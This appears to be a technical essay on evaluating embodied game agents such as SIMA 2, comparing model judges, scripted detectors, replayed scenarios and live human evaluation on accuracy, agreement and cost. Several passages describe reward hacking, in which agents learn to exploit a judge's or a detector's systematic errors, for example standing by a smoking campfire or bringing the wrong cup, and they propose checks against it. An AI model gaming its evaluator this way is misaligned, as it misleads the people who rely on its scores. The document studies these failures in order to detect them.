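The best-known use of a prompted judge for an embodied game agent comes from *SIMA 2*. A Gemini model watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly, and unnecessary actions lower the score. An attempt counts as a success if it scores 50 or more.

The team adjusted the prompt until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of paired attempts. This tests whether the attempt people preferred gets the higher score, but not where the pass mark should be. If the judge added 20 points to every score, the order of each pair would stay the same, but many more attempts would pass. The team doesn't report how often the tuned judge agreed with people on new pairs.

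The team then used the judge to train SIMA 2 in *ASKA*, which was new to the agent. In the first experiment, the agent practised a fixed set of tasks, such as "Pick up the sticks", "Extinguish the campfire" and "Go closer to the rain collector". The judge scored the attempts, the team trained the agent on the scored attempts, and the improved agent tried again.

At first, SIMA 2 reached 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them and averaged higher than people with at least several hours' experience of the game. The training used no human demonstrations of *ASKA*. The team also shows the improved agent finding a rain collector and putting out a campfire, which it learned to do during training.

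The same judge provided the training signal and the agent's final scores, and it also scored the human players. If it had a consistent fault, training could have taught the agent to exploit that fault, and this would have appeared as improvement in the final scores.

A simplified example shows how easily mistakes can enter the training data. Suppose the agent copies only the attempts that the judge passes. If its true success rate is $p$, the share of false passes among these is

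$$\frac{(1-b)(1-p)}{a\,p + (1-b)(1-p)}$$

If a judge is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time, 31% of the attempts the judge passes are really failures. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, 68% are. So the training data is worst for the tasks the agent most needs to learn.

False passes do more harm when they follow a pattern than when they are random, because the agent can learn to exploit the pattern. For example, if the judge often passes an agent that stands facing a smoky but still burning campfire, the agent can learn to stand there, and its score will rise without the fire going out.

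The agent's higher average score also doesn't establish that it followed instructions better than the human players did. The agent had trained for several rounds on the rubric, which rewards directness, while the players may never have seen it. A player who looks around before picking up the sticks could lose points without doing anything an instructor would mind.

In another experiment, the team trained SIMA 2 in city scenes generated by Genie 3 and tested it in natural ones, where scores rose on most of the new tasks. This is a good test of whether the agent's skills transfer to new places, but the same judge scored both sets of scenes, so scores could have risen partly because the agent learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

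### Progress through the game

The team ran one check that didn't depend on the judge. People gave instructions to the original and improved agents as the agents worked through *ASKA*'s technology tree, the sequence of things a player must gather and build to advance. The improved agent got much further and built a shelter within the one-hour limit.

Whatever mistakes the judge makes, the agent can build a shelter only if it has the right materials and makes the right menu choices. It must therefore have learned some useful skills, so its self-improvement is unlikely to have been only in satisfying the judge.

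But the agent in this check came from a second experiment, not the one whose agent passed all the fixed tasks. In the second experiment, another Gemini model proposed the practice tasks and concentrated on the agent's weaker skills, such as crafting. The result therefore supports the general method but doesn't confirm the scores from the first experiment. It also measures how far a person and an agent can progress together. As in *The Gunk*, a guide who knows the agent well can choose instructions that suit it, and the team doesn't report how many instructions the agent needed or misunderstood.

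### Agents that learn to satisfy the judge

This problem is generally called over-optimisation. Past some point, training raises the judge's score without improving what the score is supposed to measure, and may even make it worse. In an extreme case from the 2022 Playhouse experiments, the judges were scripted detectors, and DeepMind trained one agent on the programmed rewards for the six scripted probe tasks. The agent did well on those tasks but poorly when raters judged it on people's requests. The researchers attribute this to its skills not carrying over to the variety of human requests, so it may not have exploited any loophole.

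As an invented example of how an agent could exploit a model judge, suppose the instructor always wants the white cup, but the judge accepts any cup. Before training, the agent brings the white cup in 40 of 100 attempts, brings the red one in 10, and drops the cup in 50. After training, it brings the white cup 50 times, brings the red one 40 times, and drops the cup 10 times. The judge's score rises from 50% to 90%, but the true success rate rises only from 40% to 50%, and the instructor gets the wrong cup four times as often.

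A judge can also become less accurate as the agent improves, even if the judge doesn't change. If the agent first stops making the mistakes the judge catches, a growing share of its remaining failures are ones the judge can't detect.

That shift alone can look like progress. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time before and after training, and the judge always passes 90% of its successes. If the share of failures the judge passes rises from 30% to 50%, the agent's score rises from 60% to 70%. Correcting both scores with the judge's original error rates would make the false gain larger, with the success rate appearing to rise from 50% to about 67%.

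The risk is greatest when the agent helps build its own judge. Li and colleagues describe one such verifier that reported 699 successes, 91% of which were false.

### A stronger check for ASKA

The *ASKA* experiment would benefit most from human verdicts on the attempts the judge scored, from both before and after training. The SIMA 2 team already collected such verdicts in other games, with five raters for each video. The raters shouldn't know which agent they are watching or what score the judge gave. If the judge's pass rate rose by 60 points and the raters' by 55, most of the improvement would be real. If the raters' rose by only 20, the agent would mainly have learned to get passes from the judge that human raters wouldn't give.

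The team had also tested SIMA 2 on programmed *ASKA* tasks before this training. Running them again on the improved agent would have taken little effort, and scoring mistakes on these tasks are unlikely to match those of a video model. A second model judge would be a weaker check, because two models can both tend to pass anything that looks finished.

Testing the agent on new instructions and starting points would show whether it had learned to follow requests or had only memorised what to do on the practice tasks. Some instructions should differ only in the object or place they name, so that an agent that habitually goes to the nearest campfire would fail. To measure intent, players who didn't work on the agent should also make their own requests and judge the results, without knowing which version they are playing with.

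Researchers should repeat these checks in each round of training, using a fresh sample of attempts the judge passed and attempts it rejected. The sample also has to grow as the agent improves, because a better agent produces fewer failures on which to test the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 30% of failures. If 200 attempts include 150 failures, researchers can estimate that error rate to within about 7 percentage points either way. If they include only 20 failures, the margin is about 20 points.

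## How well do the methods agree, and what do their disagreements show?

A developer choosing between agents may only need to know which is better, not how often each succeeds. In 2022, DeepMind scored the same Playhouse agents with several methods and measured how closely the ranking from each cheaper method matched the ranking from live evaluation.

### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$. It ignores the scores themselves and compares only the agents' positions. Here are five invented agents:

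| Agent | Live score | Live rank | Video test score | Video test rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 1 | 70% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 75% | 2 | 74% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 3 | 48% | 4 | 1 |
| D | 52% | 4 | 55% | 3 | 1 |
| E | 20% | 5 | 12% | 5 | 0 |

With $n$ agents, no ties, and $d_i$ as the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

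A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated orders average 0. At 0.8, the video test puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order.

A correlation from so few agents is weak evidence. Five agents can be ranked in 120 ways, and eight of those rankings would give a correlation of 0.8 or better, so a test that ranked agents at random would reach that about 7% of the time. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares robots in simulation with real ones, pools its results across tasks because each task has only four methods to rank.

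The measure also ignores how far apart two swapped neighbours are in true score. Misordering A and B matters here because A is 14 points better, but $\rho$ would be the same if A led by half a point. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore adds mean maximum rank violation. For each agent, this measure looks at the other agents that the test ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest true gap. It then averages these gaps over all agents. For the five agents this gives $(14+14+18+18+0)/5 = 12.8$ points.

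### DeepMind's 2022 comparison

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares live scores with three cheaper measures. The first is log probability, the average logarithm of the probability an agent gives to what people did in recordings not used to train it. The second is a set of scripted probe tasks that use programmed detectors. The third is the Standardised Test Suite (STS), which uses raters who watch replayed scenarios.

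| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.46 | .045 | 0.01 to 0.76 |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 | .003 | 0.26 to 0.85 |
| STS | 0.81 | below .001 | 0.56 to 0.92 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated. DeepMind did not calculate the intervals. Later, this section explains how they were calculated.

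The researchers found both automatic measures useful for spotting a particularly bad agent, but too noisy to trust for agents above a certain level of skill. The two measures hardly agreed with each other (their correlation was not statistically significant, $p = .35$). The STS agreed with each of them more closely than live evaluation did. DeepMind takes this as a sign that the STS captures both natural interaction and the narrower skills. Another possible explanation is that the STS and the automatic measures give every agent the same material, while live scores vary with what instructors happen to ask.

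### Why predicting human actions is a poor guide

Log probability, like the training score, gives an idle moment as much weight as a decisive grasp. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, 999 of them routine and one in which the player grasps the cup. Agent A gives the routine actions a probability of 0.80 and the grasp 0.50. Agent B gives them 0.82 and 0.01. Their average log probabilities are

$$A:\ \frac{999\ln 0.80 + \ln 0.50}{1000} \approx -0.224, \qquad B:\ \frac{999\ln 0.82 + \ln 0.01}{1000} \approx -0.203$$

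B scores better, although it would rarely pick up the cup at the right moment. DeepMind's example is a T-shaped maze, where the only action that matters is the turn at the junction.

Log probability also does little to separate good agents from each other. Nobody can predict exactly when a person will pause or look around, so good agents all score close to the highest log probability that anyone can reach. Abi Raad and colleagues saw the same thing in commercial games, where log probability had at most a weak relationship with performance beyond the most basic skills.

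A second problem is that the recordings show only situations that people got themselves into. An agent acting alone drifts into others, and some of its failures can't occur in a recording. Cowling (2026) studied this in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, using a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He trained several kinds of imitation model on 12 to 200 demonstrations and scored 82 trained versions by the average error of their predicted movements on 25 held-out demonstrations. He then compared these errors with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm.

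With 200 demonstrations, the models that predicted people best tended to succeed least often, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success across five groups of models. The group with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, mostly because the arm never left its resting position, which never happened in the demonstrations. Part of the reversal comes from scoring some models over longer stretches of movement than others, and five groups is a small sample. But two models that Cowling scored over the same stretch had nearly equal errors and succeeded 38% and 73% of the time. When the arm moved, they succeeded 71% and 73% of the time, so nearly all of the difference came from whether the arm started moving.

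Idle moments in the training recordings seem to have caused much of this. When Cowling removed the pause before the demonstrator's first movement from the recordings for the worst group, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The prediction errors did not reflect this improvement.

Prediction scores can mislead even when they are used to compare the same agent at different points in training. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, a model trained on 100 demonstrations had its lowest prediction loss early in training, when its success rate was 0%. By the end of training, its loss had more than doubled, but its success rate had risen to 10%.

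Recorded play can still make a useful test if the questions are well chosen. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GameHorizon Suite*, built thousands of multiple-choice questions from 5,000 hours of expert play in 21 commercial games. The questions cover, for example, what action is happening now, what should come next, or how to break a goal into steps. The researchers report a clear positive association between scores on these questions and success in live games. Their software split the recordings at important changes of action, so the questions probably give long idle stretches much less weight than log probability does. The study also covers models of very different ability, which a rough test can rank more easily than closely related models.

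### How firm is the 0.81?

DeepMind's text doesn't state how many agents the comparison included, but the p-values give it away. The standard test converts a correlation into

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and looks up the p-value for that $t$. The published pairs, 0.46 with .045 and 0.64 with .003, fit about 19 agents. For the interval, a statistician first stretches the correlation onto a scale where the chance variation is roughly even:

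$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad SE_z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{16}} = 0.25$$

For the rank correlation of 0.81, $z$ is 1.13. An interval of about two standard errors on either side runs from 0.64 to 1.62, which converts back to correlations of 0.56 to 0.92. Intervals calculated this way are slightly too narrow, because the formula was designed for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

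The intervals for the STS and the scripted probe tasks overlap widely, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good, because both correlations use the same agents and live scores and so share some chance variation. A fairer test needs the correlation between the STS and the probe tasks, which was above 0.64. If it was 0.7, the STS led the probe tasks by about 1.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but could easily be luck. Under a similar assumption, the STS led log probability by a little more than two standard errors. DeepMind therefore had fairly good evidence that the STS beats log probability, but only weak evidence that it beats the probe tasks.

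The choice of agents matters as much as their number. Those that the paper describes are all versions of one imitation agent. Some are larger or have an extra component, but others are deliberately weakened: one learned from a quarter of the data, one from a sixteenth, and one had no vision. Almost any sensible test will put a blind agent near the bottom. Suppose that 4 of the 19 agents take the last four places in the same order on both tests, and that the orders of the other 15 are completely unrelated. The correlation would still average

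$$1 - \frac{6 \times 560}{19 \times 360} \approx 0.51$$

which is higher than the published figure for log probability. (The 560 is the average sum of squared rank differences for 15 agents in random order.) A developer choosing between two good agents would learn nothing from such a test.

Two measures may also agree only because both reflect how much training data an agent had, since more data tends to improve every score. When Cowling checked for this, the correlation between prediction error and success for one kind of model was −0.88, but the number of demonstrations alone would have produced about −0.89. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, lower error no longer went with higher success. DeepMind could run the same check on the STS by comparing only agents of the same size trained on the same data.

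*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* also points out that researchers can select scenarios by how they affect the correlation with live evaluation. The paper presents this as a strength, and it could improve the test. But if researchers choose scenarios because they fit 19 known agents, the correlation for those agents will be inflated. To find out whether the test improved, they would have to try it on agents they didn't use to choose the scenarios.

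### Same ranking, different verdicts

Even a secure rank correlation between two methods is weak evidence that they agree on individual attempts. *OCTAVE* (2026), a test of AI systems that write browser games, shows how much rank correlation and agreement on individual attempts can differ. People and an automated judge checked generated games against the same requirements. The judge relied on the source code, while the people watched what the games did.

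| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Person satisfied | 102 | 81 |
| Person not satisfied | 11 | 47 |

People were satisfied with 75.9% of the requirements, and the automated judge passed 46.9%. They agreed on 149 of 241 requirements (62%), compared with about 48% expected by chance given their pass rates. Yet across the eight systems with at least 20 shared items, the rank correlation between human and automated pass rates was 0.95.

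The two results are compatible because the judge was much stricter than the people but apparently about equally strict with every system, so the order of the systems didn't change. Its verdicts would be good enough for ranking systems but would be poor feedback for someone fixing a particular game, because nearly two-thirds of the failures it reported were things that a person thought were fine. Only one person checked each game, so some of those people may have been wrong.

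Learned simulators for robots show the same pattern. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes one that reproduced the relative performance of Google's robot models in unfamiliar conditions fairly well, with an ordinary correlation of 0.86 for the strongest model. However, it underestimated how often the models succeeded. Another simulator, paired with a model judge, produced the same ranking as 8,749 human pairwise comparisons. But its comparison with real robots covers only one task and three robot models, so a random ranking would be right one time in six.

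*ManiTaskGen* (2025) compares human and model verdicts on the same 100 recorded attempts by embodied agents at household tasks. After seeing the results, its researchers kept people as the main judges of the most open-ended tasks and used automatic scoring for the three simpler levels. DeepMind's full comparison had instructors, raters and detectors all score the same agents, and nobody seems to have repeated it for newer game agents.

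### An agent trained on the test

The sharpest disagreement between methods comes from *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DeepMind improved an imitation agent in two ways, using rewards from its model of human feedback or from the detectors for the six scripted probe tasks.

The version trained on human feedback never received a reward from the probe tasks, but it beat the imitation agent on all six. On the positioning task, its success rate roughly doubled. Raters also judged it significantly better on the 162 harder replayed scenarios. On both tests, it beat an imitation-only agent more than twice its size.

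The version trained on the detectors did well on the probe tasks and poorly on the 162 scenarios. A researcher who looked only at the detectors would have thought it a success. An agent can master the fixed wording of the probe instructions without learning to handle the variety of requests people make. The paper says this agent struggles with people, but the result it cites comes from the replayed scenarios, not live play. Those scenarios were also unusually hard, so the agent might have done better on everyday requests.

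The probe tasks had tracked live evaluation reasonably well a few months earlier, with a correlation of 0.64 for agents that hadn't trained on the tasks. If such an agent could lift the right object on command, it had probably learned something general about words and objects that also helped it with instructors. When the agent was rewarded for the probe score itself, it could raise the score without this general learning. People often call this kind of over-optimisation Goodhart's law.

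One such agent can lower a correlation a lot. If DeepMind had added a twentieth agent that ranked first on the probe tasks and last in live evaluation, the correlation would have fallen from 0.64 to about 0.41. A published correlation therefore applies only to agents developed in roughly the same way as the ones used to calculate it.

A score is more convincing when the agent wasn't trained on it. The human-feedback agent's gains on the probe tasks are therefore good evidence, but SIMA 2's final scores in *ASKA* are not, because they came from the judge used to train it.

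### SIMA 2's two sets of tasks

The results in *SIMA 2* look like evidence that automatic checks and human raters agree. Averaged over the training environments, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate under both methods, an improvement the team calls "remarkably consistent".

The two sets contain different tasks, however. Raters judged the ones for which nobody could easily write a detector. The newer agent did better on both kinds of task, but no attempt in the comparison was judged by both a rater and a detector, so the result doesn't show whether the two would agree on any one attempt.

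The comparison also covers only two agents, which can be ranked in only two ways, and they are far apart in ability. SIMA 2 has a Gemini model at its core, while SIMA 1 learned language from scratch and couldn't reply. An improvement that large should appear on almost any reasonable test. DeepMind's 2022 agents were much closer in ability, which is when differences between methods matter most.

Even the matching ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. An agent that improves from 10% to 20% and one that improves from 40% to 80% have both doubled their success rates, but the first still fails four times out of five.

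The team could test how well its detectors agree with human raters, because it can record the attempts that the detectors judge. Raters could watch 200 attempts that the detectors passed and 200 that they failed, without knowing which were which. With five raters per video, this would take 2,000 judgments, and it would give the detectors' rates of false passes and false failures.

### What causes a disagreement

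When two methods disagree, researchers should rule out chance before looking for another cause. Suppose one agent is truly 3 points better than another, and two equally sound tests each measure the gap with a standard error of 2.4 points. Each test will rank the agents in the wrong order about 11% of the time, so if their errors are independent, the two tests will rank the agents differently nearly one time in five.

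If the disagreement is larger than that, the next step is to compare verdicts on the same attempts and count the disagreements in each direction. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) did this for 2,160 episodes of software agents handling customer service. The test's own scoring program and a model judge agreed on only 56% of them. In about 930 episodes the judge passed an agent that the program failed, and in just 17 the program passed an agent that the judge failed. Random errors would have been more evenly split, so the two were evidently applying different standards. The judge gave the same verdict on 98% of repeated calls, but that shows only that it was consistent. The researchers needed human verdicts to find out whether the judge or the program was right.

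**The detector passes behavior that nobody intended.** An agent that flicks through every menu will briefly open the right one, and some of SIMA's earlier detectors counted that as success. Researchers can find such errors by watching a sample of passes or by running the detector on attempts at a different instruction from the same starting point. If the check for "open the map" passes 60 of 100 attempts when the agent is asked to open the map, and 45 of 100 when it is asked to open the inventory, most of the 60 passes are not evidence that it followed the instruction.

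**In some disagreements, the agent did what the person wanted and the detector missed it.** People failed DeepMind's scripted "near" task 35% of the time, even though the request is very simple. To catch such errors, researchers need to watch the failed attempts and test every detector on people before testing any agents. If competent people often fail a task, either the detector's rule is wrong or the task is harder than its author thought.

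**The rater is stricter than the instructor.** STS raters failed people who made a row of potted plants with the plants on their sides. Only some instructors would have minded. If raters give a reason for each failure (wrong object, unfinished, untidy, did something else first), researchers can see whether the disagreement comes from misunderstood requests or strict rating. They can then show a few of the untidy cases to the instructors to check whether they mind.

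One agent can rank above another and still fail most tasks. The larger of two untrained Gemini models passed 7.0% of the automatic SIMA tasks, and the smaller passed 3.2%. A pairwise rating would show that the larger model is better, but not that both fail more than 90% of the tasks. Similarly, the overall ratings in BASALT did not show that one agent made waterfalls in poor spots. A ranking should therefore come with a success rate and, where possible, a human score on the same tasks.

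Live evaluation can hide a difference between two agents, because instructors tend to make easier requests of weaker agents. The agents may then tie in live evaluation but differ on a fixed test. To check whether this happened, researchers can restore the rooms to their original state and give each agent the requests that the other received. If both agents do better on the requests made to the agent that scored lower on the fixed test, the tie came from the easier requests, and the fixed test ranked the agents correctly.

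## What does each method cost, and how can they be combined?

Most of these checks, like live evaluation, take people's time. DeepMind's researchers built their replayed-scenario test largely because live testing was too slow and expensive to guide everyday research.

### Hours and dollars for each agent

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports roughly 2,200 five-minute live sessions for each agent, which add up to about 183 hours of instructors' time. The Standardised Test Suite (STS) needed less than a sixth of the human hours, or roughly 30. It let the team test 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer annotators, or about seven times as many agents per annotator.

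The STS takes less human time than a live test mostly because it collects fewer verdicts. It produces 1,600, at just under 70 seconds of human time each, while a live test produces about 7,700, at 86 seconds each. A live test cut down to 1,600 verdicts would take about 38 hours. The researchers attribute the saving to skipping through a video being faster than thinking of a request and playing along, but that accounts for only a small part of it.

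BASALT's organisers, Milani and colleagues, spent $14,849 on 3,049 comparisons, which took 273 hours. This works out to about $4.87 per comparison, or $873 and 16 hours for each of the 17 agents. Workers finished about three times faster than the organisers expected, so their pay of $3.75 per comparison came to nearly $44 an hour instead of the intended $15. At $15 an hour, they would have earned about $1.28 per comparison.

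For the 2021 competition, Shah and colleagues budgeted about $100 to evaluate each submission. That was too much to spend repeatedly, so they planned to pay raters only at the end, over two weeks. Until then, teams would compare one another's agents, and each team would owe one or two hours of judging for every new submission after its first. This is a cheap way to get practice feedback, but teams have a stake in how their rivals score.

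For a model judge, the main expense is usually the fee for processing video. Google Cloud's prices at the end of November 2026 were $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of its cheaper models. Google's documentation gives 70 tokens per video frame as the default for Gemini 3 models. At one frame per second, a one-minute video uses 4,200 tokens. Allowing 800 more for the instruction and rubric, and 1,000 for the model's reasoning and answer, a verdict costs

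$$\frac{5{,}000\times 0.75 + 1{,}000\times 3.75}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0075$$

or three-quarters of a cent. Judging 1,600 videos would cost $12. The price of this model doubles on January 1, 2027, and the newer Gemini 4 Neon would cost about $48 for the same work if it uses as many tokens. For jobs that can wait, Google charges half.

One frame per second is too few for some game tasks. In a three-second task, the judge would see only three frames, which could easily miss a brief menu selection. Ten frames per second would raise the cost to about 3.6 cents per one-minute video, still far below the cost of a rater. Long recordings cost more. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reports close to $0.10 per question on a test with hour-long videos, using Gemini 3.7 Flash in a mode that processes less of the video.

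DeepMind didn't publish its participants' pay, so the table uses $15 an hour for the two Playhouse methods.

| Method | Set-up work | Human time per agent | Money per agent | Delay | Cost of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live evaluation | Prompts, instructors, an agent that runs in real time | 183 hours | About $2,750 | Depends on how many instructors are free | The full test again |
| Replayed scenarios (STS) | Recordings, 160 chosen scenarios, software to restore the room | About 30 hours | About $460 | Shorter, with 5.5 times as many agents a month | New continuations and ratings |
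| Pairwise rating (BASALT 2022) | Task descriptions, rating form, screening of workers | About 16 hours | $873 | Collected from November to January | New comparisons with old agents |
| Scripted detectors | A tested rule for every task | Almost none | Computing time | None once the attempts finish | Computing time |
| Model judge | A rubric and human verdicts to check it against | Only for checking | About $12 for 1,600 short videos | Short | The fee and a fresh human check |

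These figures cover different tasks, so they don't show which method is cheapest for the same task. A BASALT rater watches two videos that may each last several minutes and then fills in a long form, while an STS rater marks one short errand.

Adding a single agent to BASALT's published pool would cost about $700 and take about 13 hours, assuming 36 comparisons on each of the four tasks. Using the existing pool saves less than it might seem to, because a comparison with an old agent mainly refines the new agent's rating, while a comparison between two unrated agents refines both.

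Nearly all the time a scripted detector takes is the programmer's. Five raters, at 70 seconds each, would spend nearly six minutes on every attempt, so a detector that took four hours to write and test would save time after about 40 attempts. However, DeepMind's researchers warn that nobody can know which scripted tasks will track human judgments until someone has built them, so some of this work will be wasted.

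### Telling 80% from 85%

Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 85%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the two success rates, the number of independent attempts each agent needs is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.2875}{0.0025} \approx 900$$

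The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two error rates. Halving the gap to 2.5 points would require roughly four times as many attempts.

| Method | What the comparison requires | Cost for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Live evaluation | 257 sessions per agent | 43 hours |
| Replayed scenarios, one rater | 900 different scenarios | 34 hours |
| Replayed scenarios, five raters | 900 different scenarios | 172 hours |
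| Pairwise rating at BASALT's prices | 900 pairs of videos | 80 hours, $4,380 |
| Scripted detectors | 900 attempts per agent | Computing time |
| Model judge at $0.0075 a video | 900 attempts per agent | $13.50 |

The pairwise figure assumes that raters choose a winner only when one agent succeeds and the other fails, and otherwise call a draw. The better agent would then win 17% of pairs and lose 12%. If raters also notice reliable differences in quality, the comparison needs fewer pairs.

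The STS has only 160 scenarios, but both agents face the same ones, which makes a difference between them easier to detect. With the correlations assumed earlier (0.5 between attempts at one scenario and 0.6 between the two agents), the existing suite has about a 70% chance of detecting the five-point gap. Reaching 80% would take about 200 scenarios.

All these figures also hold only if every verdict is correct. If a judge, human or model, is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures, the measured gap shrinks to four points, and each agent needs about 1,780 attempts. At 77% accuracy, the best overall result on *FailBench*, each agent needs about 4,700 attempts. A model could judge all 9,400 videos for about $70, but the two agents would have to play for 157 hours in total if each attempt lasted a minute.

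### Using the cheap methods first

DeepMind's 500 or more STS evaluations took 30 hours of human work each, or about 15,000 hours in total. Evaluating the same agents live would have taken over 90,000 hours. A team with 500 candidates could run scripted checks on all of them, test the best 50 on the STS's replayed scenarios, and test the best five with live instructors. This would take about 2,400 hours of human work.

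Scripted checks belong in the training stage because they give a result while there is still time to stop a bad run. Simple counts of the agent's actions can also help. In recordings of people building a *Minecraft* house, Milani and colleagues found about 180 right clicks per episode. Players place blocks by right-clicking, so an agent that never right-clicks has built nothing. Milani and colleagues warn against training an agent to raise such counts, which it could do by clicking at random.

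The first filter should be loose, because scripted scores are unreliable for ranking good agents. A team that keeps only the top tenth may discard its best agent. The team can check by sending a few randomly chosen rejects to the next stage. If they often do well there, the filter is too strict.

Replayed scenarios are well suited to choosing between the remaining versions. The team should then run live evaluations before making any strong claim, such as that an agent follows ordinary people's instructions as well as a person does. By then, it has only a few agents to test and can run enough sessions. It should also set aside some replayed scenarios until the end, to check the chosen agent on requests that weren't used to choose it.

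### Correcting many cheap verdicts with a few human ones

Researchers can also combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions in one estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses the labels to correct the predictions, without assuming anything about how good the predictions are.

Suppose a model judge scores all of an agent's attempts, and people also score a random sample of them. Let $F$ be the judge's verdict and $Y$ the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With $N$ attempts that only the judge scored and $n$ that both scored, the estimated success rate is

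$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - F_j)$$

The first term is the judge's pass rate. The second is the average difference between the human and model verdicts, which corrects the judge's bias.

For example, an agent makes 2,200 attempts, and people score 200 of them. Among the other 2,000, the judge passes 1,480, or 74%. The 200 shared attempts come out like this:

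| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human passed | 126 | 6 |
| Human failed | 24 | 44 |

People passed 132 and the judge passed 150, so the correction is $(132-150)/200$, or −9 points. The estimate is $74 - 9 = 65\%$.

Using the 200 human verdicts alone would give 66%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 2.8. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this with a weight, $\lambda$, that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

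$$\hat p_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - \lambda F_j)$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human verdicts, and at $\lambda = 1$, it is the original formula. Here the best $\lambda$ is about 0.65, which lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. Without the judge, the team would need about 330 human verdicts to get the same standard error. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, the best $\lambda$ would be zero, and the team would have lost only the money it spent on running the judge.

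To compare two agents on the same scenarios, researchers replace each verdict with the difference between the agents' verdicts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026) show that if automatic scores far outnumber human ones, the share of human labels saved is then roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and 0.8 saves nearly two-thirds. They tested the method on machine translation, but the mathematics applies equally to game agents.

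Even a cheap judge leaves many human verdicts to collect. In the 80% versus 85% example, a judge that is right 90% of the time reduces the human verdicts needed from 900 per agent to about 450, however many extra attempts it scores. A judge that is right 77% of the time reduces them only to about 730. A more accurate judge is therefore worth paying for, because even at four times the price it is cheap compared with hundreds of human verdicts.

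### When the correction fails

The people must score a random sample of the same agent's attempts. If they had checked only attempts that the judge passed in the example, they would have found 24 mistakes in 150 passes and no wrongly failed attempts. The correction would have been −16 points, giving an estimate of 58% instead of 65%.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar systems, recommends using raters differently, to review cases where a learned judge is uncertain. This improves the verdicts on those attempts, but they are unusually hard, so the judge's error rate on them doesn't apply to the rest. A team can review both these cases and a random sample, as long as it calculates the correction from the random sample alone.

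The random sample also has to match the attempts in every other way, including the agent version and the game. Human verdicts on last month's agent can't correct the judge's scores for this month's, because the new agent may make mistakes that the judge misses. Nor can verdicts from *Valheim* correct scores from *ASKA*. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the method to robots, using simulated results in place of a judge's scores and running real trials in environments chosen uniformly at random.

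*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that the predictions must be independent of the labelled data. If researchers adjust a judge's prompt until it agrees with 200 human verdicts, the judge will look more accurate on those 200 than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. They need a new sample of human verdicts for the estimate.

If an agent attempts each scenario several times, researchers should sample whole scenarios instead of single attempts. The usual formula may be unreliable with only a few dozen scenarios, so Gao and colleagues offer a test for small samples that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

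Even when all these conditions hold, the corrected estimate reflects only the judgment of whoever supplied the trusted verdicts. If raters mark the red cup as correct because they can't know that the instructor wanted the white one, the estimate will count it as a success. For the estimate to reflect intent, the instructors themselves need to supply the trusted verdicts.

### Choosing a method for the question

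To find out whether a new version is better, a team should run the old and new versions on the same replayed scenarios. For open-ended tasks such as building a house, raters can usually judge which of two attempts from matched starting points is better more reliably than they can judge whether each attempt passes. Scripted checks are enough if the change concerns something they measure well, such as opening menus, and neither version has trained on those checks.

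To find out whether an agent succeeds often enough to use, a team needs the agent's live success rate on requests from its intended users, and the success rate of human solvers. The acceptable rate depends on how serious a failure is. An instructor may tolerate getting the wrong cup one time in ten, but not having a house fall down that often.

To find a missing skill, researchers need many scenarios of each kind rather than a large overall sample. Estimating a 70% success rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 84 independent attempts per category, or 1,344 across the 16 STS categories. Scripted probes can supply these attempts cheaply for simple skills. For tasks like BASALT's waterfall, detailed questions on the rating form are more useful.

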